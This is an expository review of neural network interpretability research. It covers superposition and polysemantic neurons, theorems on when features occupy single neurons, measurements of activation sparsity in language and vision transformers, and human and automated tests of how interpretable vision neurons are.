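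Neurons can also share features when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one as the pattern (1, 1) and the other as (1, −1). Both neurons take part in both features, but the features don't interfere because their patterns are perpendicular. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence of superposition, since the features may just not line up with individual neurons.

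### Why features might line up with neurons

Whether features are likely to line up with neurons depends on the layer. If there is no nonlinearity between the weights that produce a layer's values and the weights that read them, other coordinates work equally well, as in Smolensky's analysis, because the second set of weights can undo the change. A single coordinate is therefore no more likely to have a meaning than any other direction. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give two examples: word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent words) and the residual stream of a transformer (a running total that each layer reads from and adds to).

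A nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately removes this freedom. ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, changes the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the pair by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the original coordinates are special, and Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis. Such a basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. AlexNet has a privileged basis, and when Bau and colleagues rotated one of its layers, they found fewer detectors, which suggests that its features line up with neurons at least partly.

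### A model that stores more features than it has room for

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to test whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions and then recover them. Its input x is an artificial list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to m numbers, fewer than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

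h = Wx, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training minimises the average of Σ_i I_i(x_i − x′_i)², where I_i is the importance of feature i.

Suppose feature i has the value 1 and all others are zero. The output for i should be 1 and the other outputs should be 0, so the loss is

I_i(1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} I_j ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)².

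The first term is the loss from representing feature i poorly. The second is interference, the false signal that feature i produces in the outputs for other features. Without ReLU, any overlap between directions causes interference, and Elhage and colleagues show that representing more features than dimensions is never worthwhile in that case. With ReLU, an overlap adds nothing to the second term if W_j·W_i is negative, and a small negative offset can cancel a small positive overlap.

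Interference becomes harder to avoid when several features are active together. Take two equally important features and a single dimension. The network could use the dimension for the first feature and always output the average value for the second. Or it could give them opposite directions, with W = (1, −1), so that the outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These outputs are exactly right unless both features are active. If each is active with probability p = 1 − S, independently of the other, the average loss is p/3 − p²/4 for the first solution and p²/3 for the second:

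| How often each feature is active | Loss if one feature gets the dimension | Loss if the two share it |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 50% of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 |
| 1% of the time | 0.0033 | 0.00003 |

Sharing is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The loss from sharing falls with the square of p because errors occur only when both features are active at once. If the second feature is a tenth as important, sharing is better only when p is below 16%. When Elhage and colleagues trained such networks, they found abrupt switches between leaving out a feature, letting it share a dimension and giving it a dimension of its own.

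They also trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five were always active, it gave perpendicular directions to the two most important and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and still left out the fifth. At 90% absence, it represented all five in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

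If five directions of length 1 form a regular pentagon, neighbours are 72 degrees apart and overlap by 0.31, while the other pairs are 144 degrees apart and overlap by −0.81. When one feature has the value 1 and the others are 0, the outputs before the offset and ReLU are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the other two. ReLU removes the negative values, and a slight negative offset reduces the 0.31s. The trained network's directions are slightly longer than 1, which compensates for the offset.

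When two neighbouring features are active, the error is small, since each has an output of 1.31 and the other outputs are all negative. The error is serious when the two active features are not neighbours. Each then has an output of only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them has the strongest output, 0.62. Such errors are rare when each feature is absent 90% of the time, because two or more features are active in only 8% of inputs. If each feature is absent 80% of the time, that share rises to 26%.

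"Sparse" in this theory describes the features, not the neurons. A single active feature in the pentagon generally makes both hidden numbers non-zero, so the hidden layer is dense however rare the features are. The number of active neurons in real networks has to be measured separately.

The toy model also explains directions better than it explains neurons. Its hidden layer has no nonlinearity, so rotating the pentagon does not change the model's output. But Elhage and colleagues also studied toy models with a privileged basis, and report that both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can form in them. They found that features that always occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while features that never occurred together tended to get opposite ones. This makes sense because features that never occur together can share a dimension without errors.

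The main difficulty in applying the theory to real networks is that the toy model starts with a known list of features, which real networks lack. Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They acknowledge that this definition is slightly circular, and that it is very unclear which of the toy model's results carry over to real networks.

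### How many features can be active at once

The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions. If a layer represents each feature as a direction, this count alone would allow it an almost unlimited number of features. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses frame theory, the mathematics of sets with more vectors than dimensions, to find how many features can be active at once.

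For n directions of length 1 in a layer of d neurons, a known result called the Welch–Rankin bound states that the largest overlap between any two, ignoring its sign, is at least

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

For 1,000 features in 100 neurons, the bound is 0.095. With far more features it approaches 1/√d, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons, although sets of directions can't always reach the bound. Suppose every pair of directions overlaps by about 1/√d. Each active feature then adds or subtracts about that much from the output for every inactive one. If the contributions from k active features all have the same sign, the interference is k/√d, which is as strong as a real signal when k reaches √d. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and the interference is only about √(k/d), so the layer can tolerate many more active features.

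Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove precise versions of these estimates for the same formula as the toy model, ReLU(WᵀWx + b), when each feature is either 0 or 1. If the directions overlap little and cover the space almost evenly, the non-zero outputs match the active features exactly, with high probability, when the average number of active features is at most of order d/log n. For the match to hold for every possible combination of features, the number must be much smaller, of order √(d/log n) for random directions and √d for equiangular tight frames, which are sets of directions in which all pairs overlap equally. With 10,000 neurons (d) and a million features (n), and ignoring constant factors, the limit is about 720 for a match with high probability. For a match on every combination, it is about 27 with random directions and 100 with equiangular tight frames. A layer might therefore store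 a million features but use only a few hundred at a time.

### Mixed neurons without a shortage of room

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by chance in networks that have more than enough neurons to represent each feature separately. Lecomte and colleagues showed this in simplified models and also observed it in trained models, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) summarises the mechanism. A network's weights are random before training, so they may by chance link two features most strongly to the same neuron. Training then strengthens both connections. Noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can preserve this arrangement even though other neurons are free.

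Such coincidences can be expected even when neurons far outnumber features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, each of the 4,950 pairs of features would have a one in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs would share one on average. Reducing that average to one pair would take nearly 5,000 neurons.

The best way to remove polysemantic neurons depends on what causes them. A wider layer should help if the layer has too few neurons for its features. If the cause is chance, widening may help only slowly, and changing how training begins might work better. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* argues that to show superposition rather than chance, researchers need to recover more features from a layer than it has neurons, not just list neurons with several labels.

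Some polysemantic neurons in CLIP may have another cause. They respond to things linked only by their names, such as Philadelphia, the Philippines and people called Philip. Goh and colleagues call these neurons "conjoined". They speculate that the network may have confused the words early in training and kept the shared neuron after learning to tell them apart, but they couldn't rule out coincidence.

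In language models, the inputs can make neurons look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that a neuron may appear to respond to several concepts because the same word expresses them, as "bank" can mean a riverside or a financial institution. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) notes that language models split many words into fragments, and the same fragment can occur in words with different meanings.

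Loose definitions can also exaggerate how common polysemantic neurons are. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* treats a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most active for more than one class. In GPT-2, a language model released in 2019, the most active neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two random sets of that size would overlap by only 30%. But both classes consist of English sentences about films, so a neuron that responded only to films would count as polysemantic by this definition.

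### When the best code has one variable per neuron

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when the best possible network would represent features in separate neurons rather than mix them. They suppose that each input comes from n underlying quantities, called latent variables, such as the size and slant of a handwritten digit. An unknown but reversible function turns the list of latent variables, z, into the input. The network turns the input into m activations, h(z), and computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of those activations. The true class probabilities come in the same way from weighted sums of the latent variables. Let n′ be the number of independent weighted sums that affect these probabilities.

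If the layer has at least n′ neurons, the best network predicts the true probabilities exactly. For any two classes a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities must then be the same in the network and in reality:

(u_a − u_b)·h(z) = (w_a − w_b)·z,

where the u's are the network's output weights and the w's are the true ones. The right side is a weighted sum of latent variables, so the part of h(z) that affects the answer must consist of weighted sums too. The network has undone the complicated function that produced the input, but each neuron may still mix several latent variables.

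Zhou and Klindt prove that each neuron encodes exactly one latent variable, and each latent variable has exactly one neuron, under these further conditions:

- The numbers of neurons and latent variables are equal, and n′ is the same number.
- The latent variables are never negative. Within each class they are independent and follow exponential distributions, in which small values are common and large ones rare.
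- All classes are equally common, and the product of the latent variables' averages is the same for every class.
- Activations are never negative.
- The average variance of the activations within a class is fixed. Among equally accurate solutions, training finds the one with the lowest energy, meaning the average sum of squared activations.

A small example shows why mixing uses more energy under these conditions. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent latent variables with mean 1 and variance 1, and let a neuron output az₁ + bz₂. Its variance is a² + b², and its energy, the variance plus the square of the mean, is 2(a² + b²) + 2ab. If the variance must be 1, a neuron that encodes one variable uses energy 2, while an equal mixture uses 3. The argument depends on non-negative activations, because if a and b could have opposite signs, an equal mixture would use only 1.

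Zhou and Klindt offer the theorem as a possible explanation for grandmother cells, but its neurons stand for latent variables rather than for the classes that the network recognises. The theorem requires more classes than latent variables, so there are too few neurons for each class to have its own, and each class is instead a pattern across monosemantic neurons. An exponential variable is also almost never exactly zero, so every neuron is active to some degree for every input.

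Another theorem covers layers with fewer neurons than latent variables. Suppose at most k latent variables are non-zero for any input, and the classes depend only on n′ weighted sums of them, called measurements. Suppose also that every list with between 1 and 2k non-zero entries gives at least one non-zero measurement. Two different lists of latent variables then give different measurements, because their difference has at most 2k non-zero entries. A network with at least n′ neurons learns weighted sums that preserve the same information, so its activations determine every latent variable even though the neurons mix them. Recovering a sparse list from a few measurements is called compressed sensing, and it helps to explain why sparse autoencoders can find meaningful features.

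Here the network has enough neurons for everything the classes depend on, and the mixing comes from how the classes depend on the latent variables, whereas the network in the toy model must output more features than it has dimensions. Zhou and Klindt prove that when a layer has fewer than n′ neurons, the best h(z) is generally not made of weighted sums, so features would not be the fixed directions that the theory of superposition assumes. But this proof requires the latent variables to fill a region of n-dimensional space, which lists made up mostly of exact zeros don't do. The theorems therefore leave open whether superposition is the best solution for rare features when the network is free to encode them in any way.

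### How well the theorems hold up in practice

Zhou and Klindt tested the theorem about single neurons on artificial data with five latent variables, 100 classes and five neurons. They matched each neuron with a latent variable and averaged the correlations, so a score of 1 means a perfect match. Networks with non-negative activations approached one variable per neuron, but slowly. After a million training steps, only three of ten runs scored 0.90 or more. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, all ten runs did, and the median score was 0.987.

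They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, keeping the weight decay:

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Latent variables correlated at 0.5 | 0.968 |
| Activations may be negative | 0.968 |
| Log-normal instead of exponential latent variables | 0.668 |
| Each latent variable has a 10% chance of a flipped sign | 0.770 |
| Each latent variable has a 50% chance of a flipped sign | 0.049 |

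The result therefore depends heavily on whether the latent variables can be negative, and much less on whether the activations can. The proof relies on non-negative activations, so weight decay may favour separate neurons for reasons the theorem doesn't capture.

To test compressed sensing, Zhou and Klindt used 16 latent variables and eight neurons. With one to three variables active at a time, a method given the learned weighted sums recovered all 16 variables almost perfectly. A method that had to infer those sums from the activations alone, as a sparse autoencoder does, scored about 0.86 with one active variable and notably lower when more were active. The theorem guarantees that the information is present, so this gap reflects the difficulty of finding it. The network could compute only weighted sums of the latent variables, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary network would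 learn such a code from images.

Real networks only partly meet the assumptions. Many have non-negative activations, and ImageNet's classes are roughly equal in size. But nobody knows how many latent variables underlie photographs, or whether a true list exists. Zhou and Klindt consider this the largest gap in their account. The requirement that the numbers match exactly is particularly restrictive. In ResNet-50, 2,048 neurons feed 1,000 ImageNet classes, which can depend on at most 999 independent weighted sums, so the theorem about single neurons cannot apply to that layer.

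Zhou and Klindt therefore tested an indirect prediction. If separate networks recover the same latent variables, a neuron that is easy to interpret in one should have a close counterpart in another. They scored each neuron's interpretability automatically and measured its highest correlation with any neuron in the other network. The two measures were positively related in all 12 comparisons among four image networks, and more weakly related among three language models. In recordings from two macaques, the correlations between the two measures were only 0.158 and 0.135, neither statistically significant. The results for image networks fit the theory, but they would also arise if simple, common visual properties were both easier to interpret and more likely to appear in every network.

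## How many neurons are active at once, 2011 to 2026

The theory of superposition assumes that features are rare, but it doesn't specify how many neurons each input activates. Active neurons are easy to count in trained networks whose nonlinearity outputs exact zeros. Most current language models use nonlinearities that don't, so researchers have had to decide what "inactive" means.

### Exact zeros

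ReLU outputs exactly zero whenever a neuron's weighted sum z is negative. Many earlier networks used the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which gets close to zero for very negative sums but never reaches it. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) argued for ReLU in deep networks partly because it made them more like the brain, where an estimated 1% to 4% of neurons are active at any one time. Random weights give positive and negative sums about equally often, so about half of ReLU neurons output zero even before training.

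A neuron that outputs zero for an input can't learn from that input, so Glorot and colleagues tested whether the zeros hurt training. They compared ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^z), a smooth version of ReLU that never reaches zero. When trained on labelled images alone, ReLU networks had lower error rates than softplus networks on all four image datasets (50.9% against 53.2% on CIFAR-10). Glorot and colleagues also trained 200 networks to read handwritten digits with various strengths of L1 penalty, an extra training penalty proportional to the total size of the activations. Accuracy did not suffer until about 85% of the activations were zero.

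### Three per cent of a transformer's neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, divides text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each of its blocks contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. With ReLU, the MLP layer computes

f(x) = Σ_i ReLU(k_i · x) v_i,

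where x is the list of numbers for one token, and k_i and v_i are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron i. A neuron whose activation is zero adds nothing to the sum.

*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) counted non-zero activations. In T5-Base, a language model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, the share fell from about 50% before training to about 3% afterwards, or some 90 neurons per token. Individual layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. In ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images by treating small patches as tokens, the share was 6.3%, or about 190 of 3,072. The training objective did not reward sparseness. The team replaced ViT's usual smooth nonlinearity with ReLU so that there would be zeros to count, which lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

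Different tokens activate different neurons in T5, so the 3% figure does not come from the same 90 neurons staying on for every token while the rest stay off. Li and colleagues recorded how often each neuron in the first layer was active over 409,600 token positions. Every neuron was active at least once, and 93.5% were active less than 10% of the time. The other layers gave similar results.

Larger models were sparser, at least by percentage. In a T5 with 32 layers, many of the middle layers had fewer than 1% of their neurons active. Widening the layers also lowered the percentage of active neurons, but it raised the number active for each token.

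Li and colleagues also trained a ViT that kept only the 128 largest activations in each layer and set the others to zero. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 74.83%, against 74.85% without the limit. When 80% of the training labels were wrong, its accuracy was 30.8%, against 25.4% for the ordinary network.

### Sparse networks with nothing to recognise

One explanation for sparseness is that an image or sentence contains only a few relevant things, and the active neurons represent them. Li and colleagues tested this by removing the structure from ViT's training data. When they replaced every label with a random one, each layer still had fewer than 10% of its neurons active. The same happened when they replaced the images with random pixels. Finally, they made both images and labels random and never showed the same example twice, so the network could not memorise its training data. Some middle layers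 then had about 10% to 20% of their neurons active, still far below the initial 50%.

Without natural images or meaningful labels, early layers generally became sparser and some later layers became denser. But the main effect appeared even when the data contained nothing to recognise, so a low share of active neurons is weak evidence that those neurons stand for concepts.

### Why training switches neurons off

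Li and colleagues suggest that training itself pushes activations down. Suppose a network's output is Σ_j a_j v_j, where the a_j are ReLU activations and the v_j are random outgoing weights with an average of zero. Let the loss be half the squared distance between this output and a target y. For an active neuron i, the derivative of the loss with respect to a_i is

v_i · (Σ_j a_j v_j − y).

Averaging over the random weights removes the term with y and every term in which j differs from i. This leaves a_i times the average of ‖v_i‖², which is positive, so training lowers a_i. An active neuron initially adds noise to the output, so reducing its activation reduces the error.

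This argument applies only to the last layer and the first training step, because after that step the outgoing weights depend on the targets. The push also weakens as a_i shrinks, so it does not by itself explain why most activations end up at exactly zero.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, look for an explanation of activation sparsity that covers deep networks throughout training. A flat minimum is a setting of the weights where small changes barely increase the loss. Ordinary training tends towards such settings because its random fluctuations push the weights out of narrow minima.

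The connection with sparseness starts from the gradients of a neuron's incoming weights. For one token, let g_j be the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation of neuron j. If the neuron is active, the gradient for its incoming weights is g_j x, and if it is inactive, the gradient is zero. Squaring the gradients and adding them over all neurons in the layer gives a total G, which satisfies

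number of active neurons = G / (‖x‖² × average g_j² among active neurons).

Peng and colleagues prove that G, averaged over the training data, equals a measure of how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. Flatter minima should therefore mean fewer active neurons, if the divisor stays the same. For networks that process several tokens, they calculate the curvature as if each token had its own copy of the weights.

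When the team trained ViT-B/16 on two image collections, the curvature measure and the divisor both rose, but the divisor rose faster, so the network became sparser. The equation holds for any ReLU network, dense or sparse, so the explanation for sparsity depends on these measurements, and in them flatness plays a smaller role than the theory suggests. At most, a preference for flat minima kept the curvature from rising even more. Late in training on ImageNet, the network became somewhat denser again.

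In another experiment, Peng and colleagues designed nonlinearities that, like ReLU, are flat over a range of inputs, but whose output in that range is not zero. After training, at least 70% of the neurons in most of the deeper layers were in the flat range, while at least 70% of activations in most layers were non-zero. Training may therefore favour inputs in the flat range, and produce zeros in ReLU networks only because ReLU's output in that range is zero. The researchers had designed the functions and modified the network to strengthen the effect, so ordinary networks may show less of it.

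### Measuring sparseness without zeros

Most current language models use SiLU, which is z/(1 + e^−z), or GELU, which multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Both shrink negative sums without making them zero. SiLU turns −1 into −0.27 and −5 into −0.03. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained two models that differed only in their activation function, each with 5,632 neurons per layer. On average, the ReLU model had 911 non-zero neurons per layer and the SiLU model had all 5,632. Counting non-zero values therefore makes a SiLU model look completely dense, even if most of its activations are too small to matter.

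These models also use a gated MLP layer, which computes

W_d((W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x)),

where W_u, W_g and W_d are matrices of weights, σ is SiLU or GELU, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The list x is the input vector, σ(W_g x) is the gate vector, and W_u x is the up-projection. Their product, (W_u x) ⊙ σ(W_g x), is the intermediate vector. Its entries are the neurons' activations in the sense used so far, because they are the values that the outgoing weights in W_d multiply.

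Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, measure sparseness by how many activations can be set to zero with little loss of performance. In each vector, they keep only as many of the largest entries by absolute value as are needed to make up at least a share p of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. They apply the same p in every layer and test the model at many values of p. The critical sparsity is the highest share of zeros at which the model keeps at least 99% of its original performance.

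For example, a layer might have the five activations 6, −3, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, whose absolute values add up to 10. If p is 0.95, the rule keeps the first three, which add up to 9.6 in absolute value, and sets the other two to zero, so the sparsity is 40%. If p is 0.9, it keeps the first two and the sparsity is 60%. If p is 0.6, it keeps only the first and the sparsity is 80%. If the model's accuracy is 70% when intact, and 69.8%, 69.4% and 65% at sparsities of 40%, 60% and 80%, then the critical sparsity is 60%, because that is the highest of the three at which accuracy stays above the cut-off of 69.3% (99% of 70%).

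The table shows results averaged over nine language tasks for open models from Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). B stands for billions of weights. The last column is the number of neurons multiplied by the share of intermediate values the model needs.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity, intermediate | Critical sparsity, gate | Critical sparsity, input | Neurons kept per layer |
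|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | 22.8% | 28.5% | 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | 28.5% | 34.6% | 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | 42.1% | 43.0% | 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | 53.0% | 50.8% | 5,600 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | 26.5% | 28.1% | 4,600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | 25.5% | 35.9% | 4,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | 28.0% | 37.3% | 6,900 |
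| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4,864 | 46.5% | 17.2% | 42.0% | 2,600 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8,960 | 50.5% | 25.9% | 40.1% | 4,400 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 11,008 | 71.2% | 39.6% | 39.4% | 3,200 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18,944 | 61.0% | 37.3% | 47.9% | 7,400 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13,824 | 71.7% | 48.0% | 47.4% | 3,900 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27,648 | 65.7% | 40.2% | 54.1% | 9,500 |

Critical sparsity generally rises with model size, steadily in Gemma and Llama but unevenly in Qwen, whose 3B model has a higher critical sparsity than its 7B and 32B models. Szatkowski and colleagues think Qwen's results may be uneven partly because its depth and width do not grow in proportion. As in T5, the share of neurons needed can fall while the number rises. The largest Gemma model needs a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest one, but about 2,100 more of them in each layer.

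Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, also changes the figures, raising Gemma 3 27B's from 74.1% to 84.1% and lowering Qwen2.5 3B's from 71.2% to 59.8%. Models tend to tolerate more zeros on tasks they do well, but Szatkowski and colleagues found no clear rule, and they warn that a threshold chosen on one set of texts may not suit another.

Critical sparsity is measured by removing neurons, so it can't be compared directly with a count of zeros. It depends on both how much the neurons duplicate one another and how small their activations are. The rule selects neurons separately for each token, so a neuron that is dispensable for one token may be essential for the next. It also uses the same p in every layer. With a rule better adapted to each layer, a model might be able to do without even more neurons.

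### Experts and diffusion models

Many large language models replace each MLP layer with a mixture of experts, a set of smaller MLPs, only a few of which run for each token. This makes the layer sparse by design. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight of them (6.25%) for each token.

Szatkowski and colleagues found that activity inside the selected experts is also sparse, at least about as sparse as in ordinary models. If half of the neurons in the selected experts were dispensable for a given token, the model would need only about 3% of the layer's neurons. The average share of dispensable neurons changed little from layer to layer, but some experts had many more than others in the same layer.

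They also tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which starts with masked text and fills it in over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Its critical sparsity for intermediate values averaged 68.1%, compared with 51.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, which has nearly the same architecture. But the two averages come from different sets of tasks. On three tasks used for both models, LLaDA's critical sparsity was only slightly higher. It ranged from 50.8% on a test of pronoun reference to 83.3% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

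On a programming test, LLaDA stayed at around 80% sparsity throughout the process, but the set of active neurons soon overlapped much less with the set from the first step.

### Exact zeros in recent language models

Some recent models again use activation functions that output exact zeros. One is squared ReLU, or ReLU², which gives zero for a negative sum and z² for a positive sum z. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *BitSparse* that 92.7% of MLP activations were zero in Nemotron-H 8B, an NVIDIA language model that uses squared ReLU. With 21,504 neurons per layer, that leaves about 1,560 active. The share hardly varied across 256 batches of text, and the lowest batch average was 91.8%. In a GPT with 162 million weights, the share of zeros rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%. These figures are higher than most critical sparsities in the table, but the model loses no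 performance here because the zeros are part of its normal operation.

Restoring exact zeros can have a price. According to *Spark Transformer*, attempts to do so often lower a model's quality, add to its size or complicate its training. The experiments by Cetin and colleagues suggest that the loss can be small. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on 30 billion tokens, putting ReLU in the gate and adding an L1 penalty on the intermediate activations:

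| Gate and training | Average active neurons per layer, out of 5,632 | Average accuracy on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 5,632 | 47.1% |
| ReLU | 911 | 46.4% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 29 | 46.2% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty, reviving dead neurons | 29 | 46.6% |

With the penalty, more than 30% of neurons were dead, meaning they stayed at zero for a whole training step of about a million tokens. In the last version, the team repeatedly added random noise to the incoming gate weights of dead neurons, which revived almost all of them. The average number of active neurons stayed at 29, so the low number does not depend on many neurons being dead.

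The number of active neurons varied widely around this average. Within a layer, the maximum for a single token was often more than ten times the average. Fragments of web addresses and of words such as "doesn't", which make the next token easy to predict, activated the fewest neurons. Words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated many more, as did the first few tokens of a text, where the model has little context. Even with the strongest penalty, which left less than one neuron active on average, a few tokens activated several hundred.

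The average also fell with model size, from 39 active neurons per layer in a model with 0.5 billion weights to 24 in one with 2 billion. Layers are the same width in all these models, but the smallest model has 8 layers and the largest has 38, so the number of active neurons per token across the whole network rose from about 310 to about 910.

### The dense stream between the layers

The residual stream, which connects the layers, has no nonlinearity of its own to set values to zero, and almost every coordinate is non-zero for every token. The input vector of an MLP layer is usually a rescaled copy of the stream, so the input column in the table shows how much of the stream the MLP layers do not need. In all 13 models, the input tolerated a smaller share of zeros than the intermediate vector did (37.3% against 51.9% in Llama 3.1 8B, for example).

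The number of non-zero coordinates in the residual stream is a poor measure of how many features a token has, because the stream has no privileged basis. A single active feature can make every coordinate non-zero, as in the toy model of superposition. The count is more informative in an MLP layer, which has a privileged basis.

### What a rarely active neuron can mean

A neuron that is rarely active does not necessarily have a single meaning, even in an MLP layer. In the L1 model with 29 active neurons per layer, more than 30% of neurons were dead, so the average live neuron was active for at least 0.7% of tokens, or about 7,000 in every million. That rate would be the same whether those tokens were all place names or a mixture of place names, chemicals and legal terms.

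A code can be distributed rather than local even when few neurons are active, since there are about 10^78 ways to choose 29 neurons out of 5,632. Glorot and colleagues listed this combination, "distributed but sparse", among the advantages of ReLU.

Sparseness may make it easier for a neuron to have several meanings, because features that rarely occur together can share a neuron with little interference. A neuron that responded to seven unrelated features, each present in 0.1% of tokens, would be active for at most 0.7% of tokens. If the features occurred independently, two or more would appear together in about one token in 48,000.

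## Testing whether people can tell what a vision neuron responds to, 2020 to 2026

The claim that a neuron stands for a concept often rests on someone looking at the images that activate it most and naming what they share. There is no known correct answer to check that name against. A stricter test is to have people predict how the neuron will respond to new images, because their predictions can be checked against its actual activations. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reported the first such test on hidden neurons.

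### Choosing between two images

For each neuron in InceptionV1, participants saw the nine photographs that activated it most strongly and the nine that activated it least. They also saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and picked the one they thought activated the neuron strongly. They did not have to name anything, and random guessing would be right half the time.

Ten people took the test on 45 neurons and chose correctly 92% of the time. When artificial images optimised for the neuron replaced the 18 photographs, accuracy was 82%, and with no examples at all it was close to 50%. In a second experiment with 23 people and 80 neurons, those who knew about convolutional networks did no better than those who didn't. Accuracy was 73% when people saw only one strongly activating photograph and no weakly activating ones for contrast.

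Borowski and colleagues designed the test to maximize performance. One test photograph ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 by how strongly it activated the neuron, and the other was among the 20 lowest. They also measured activations before ReLU. The lowest-ranked photographs have negative average activations, which ReLU mostly turns into zeros, so much of the difference between photographs with very low and middling activations never reaches the next layer.

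### From nine networks to 835

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used this test to find out whether neurons are easier to understand in larger or newer networks. The nine networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million ImageNet photographs and others on 400 million images. The team tested 84 randomly chosen neurons per network, each with 30 people, and analysed 76,000 responses.

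People shown photographs as examples scored about 80% for all nine networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs were slightly harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85% but was unrelated to these scores. Sparsely active neurons, which respond to fewer images, were no easier to understand than others.

Testing every neuron this way would be too expensive. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar two images look, tuned to human judgements of similarity. Let H and L be the sets of high and low examples, h and l the two new images, and s(x, E) the average similarity of image x to the images in set E. The program's probability of choosing correctly is

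p = σ(α[(s(h, H) − s(h, L)) − (s(l, H) − s(l, L))]),

where σ is the sigmoid function and α is a constant fitted to human results. A neuron's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images.

The program's scores correlated with human scores at 0.98 when averaged over each network and at 0.80 for single neurons, close to the 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The team used the program to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two networks. The predicted average scores were 99% for the easiest neurons in both networks, and 63% and 59% for the hardest. When 236 people took the test on these neurons, their scores were close to the predictions.

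Zimmermann and colleagues then scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have lower average scores. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) attributes the differences between networks mainly to a tail of very hard neurons, which it links to superposition. A network's average can therefore be lower even when its typical neuron is just as easy. For example, if 80% of a network's neurons score 90% and the rest score 60%, the average is 84%. If the hard group grows to 30%, the average falls to 81%. Convolutional and linear layers mostly score higher than normalisation layers, according to the Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, an online companion to Zimmermann and colleagues' study.

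### Answers by elimination

A participant can choose correctly without knowing what excites the neuron. If the nine photographs that excite it least all show corn, and one of the new photographs shows corn too, the other must be the answer. A few participants in the original experiments mentioned using this strategy.

To test how well people do without informative examples, Colin and colleagues repeated the test for two of the nine networks. They replaced the strongly activating examples with photographs ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000 by how strongly they activate each neuron. These photographs carry little or no information about what excites the neuron, so people who relied only on the examples should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both significantly above chance.

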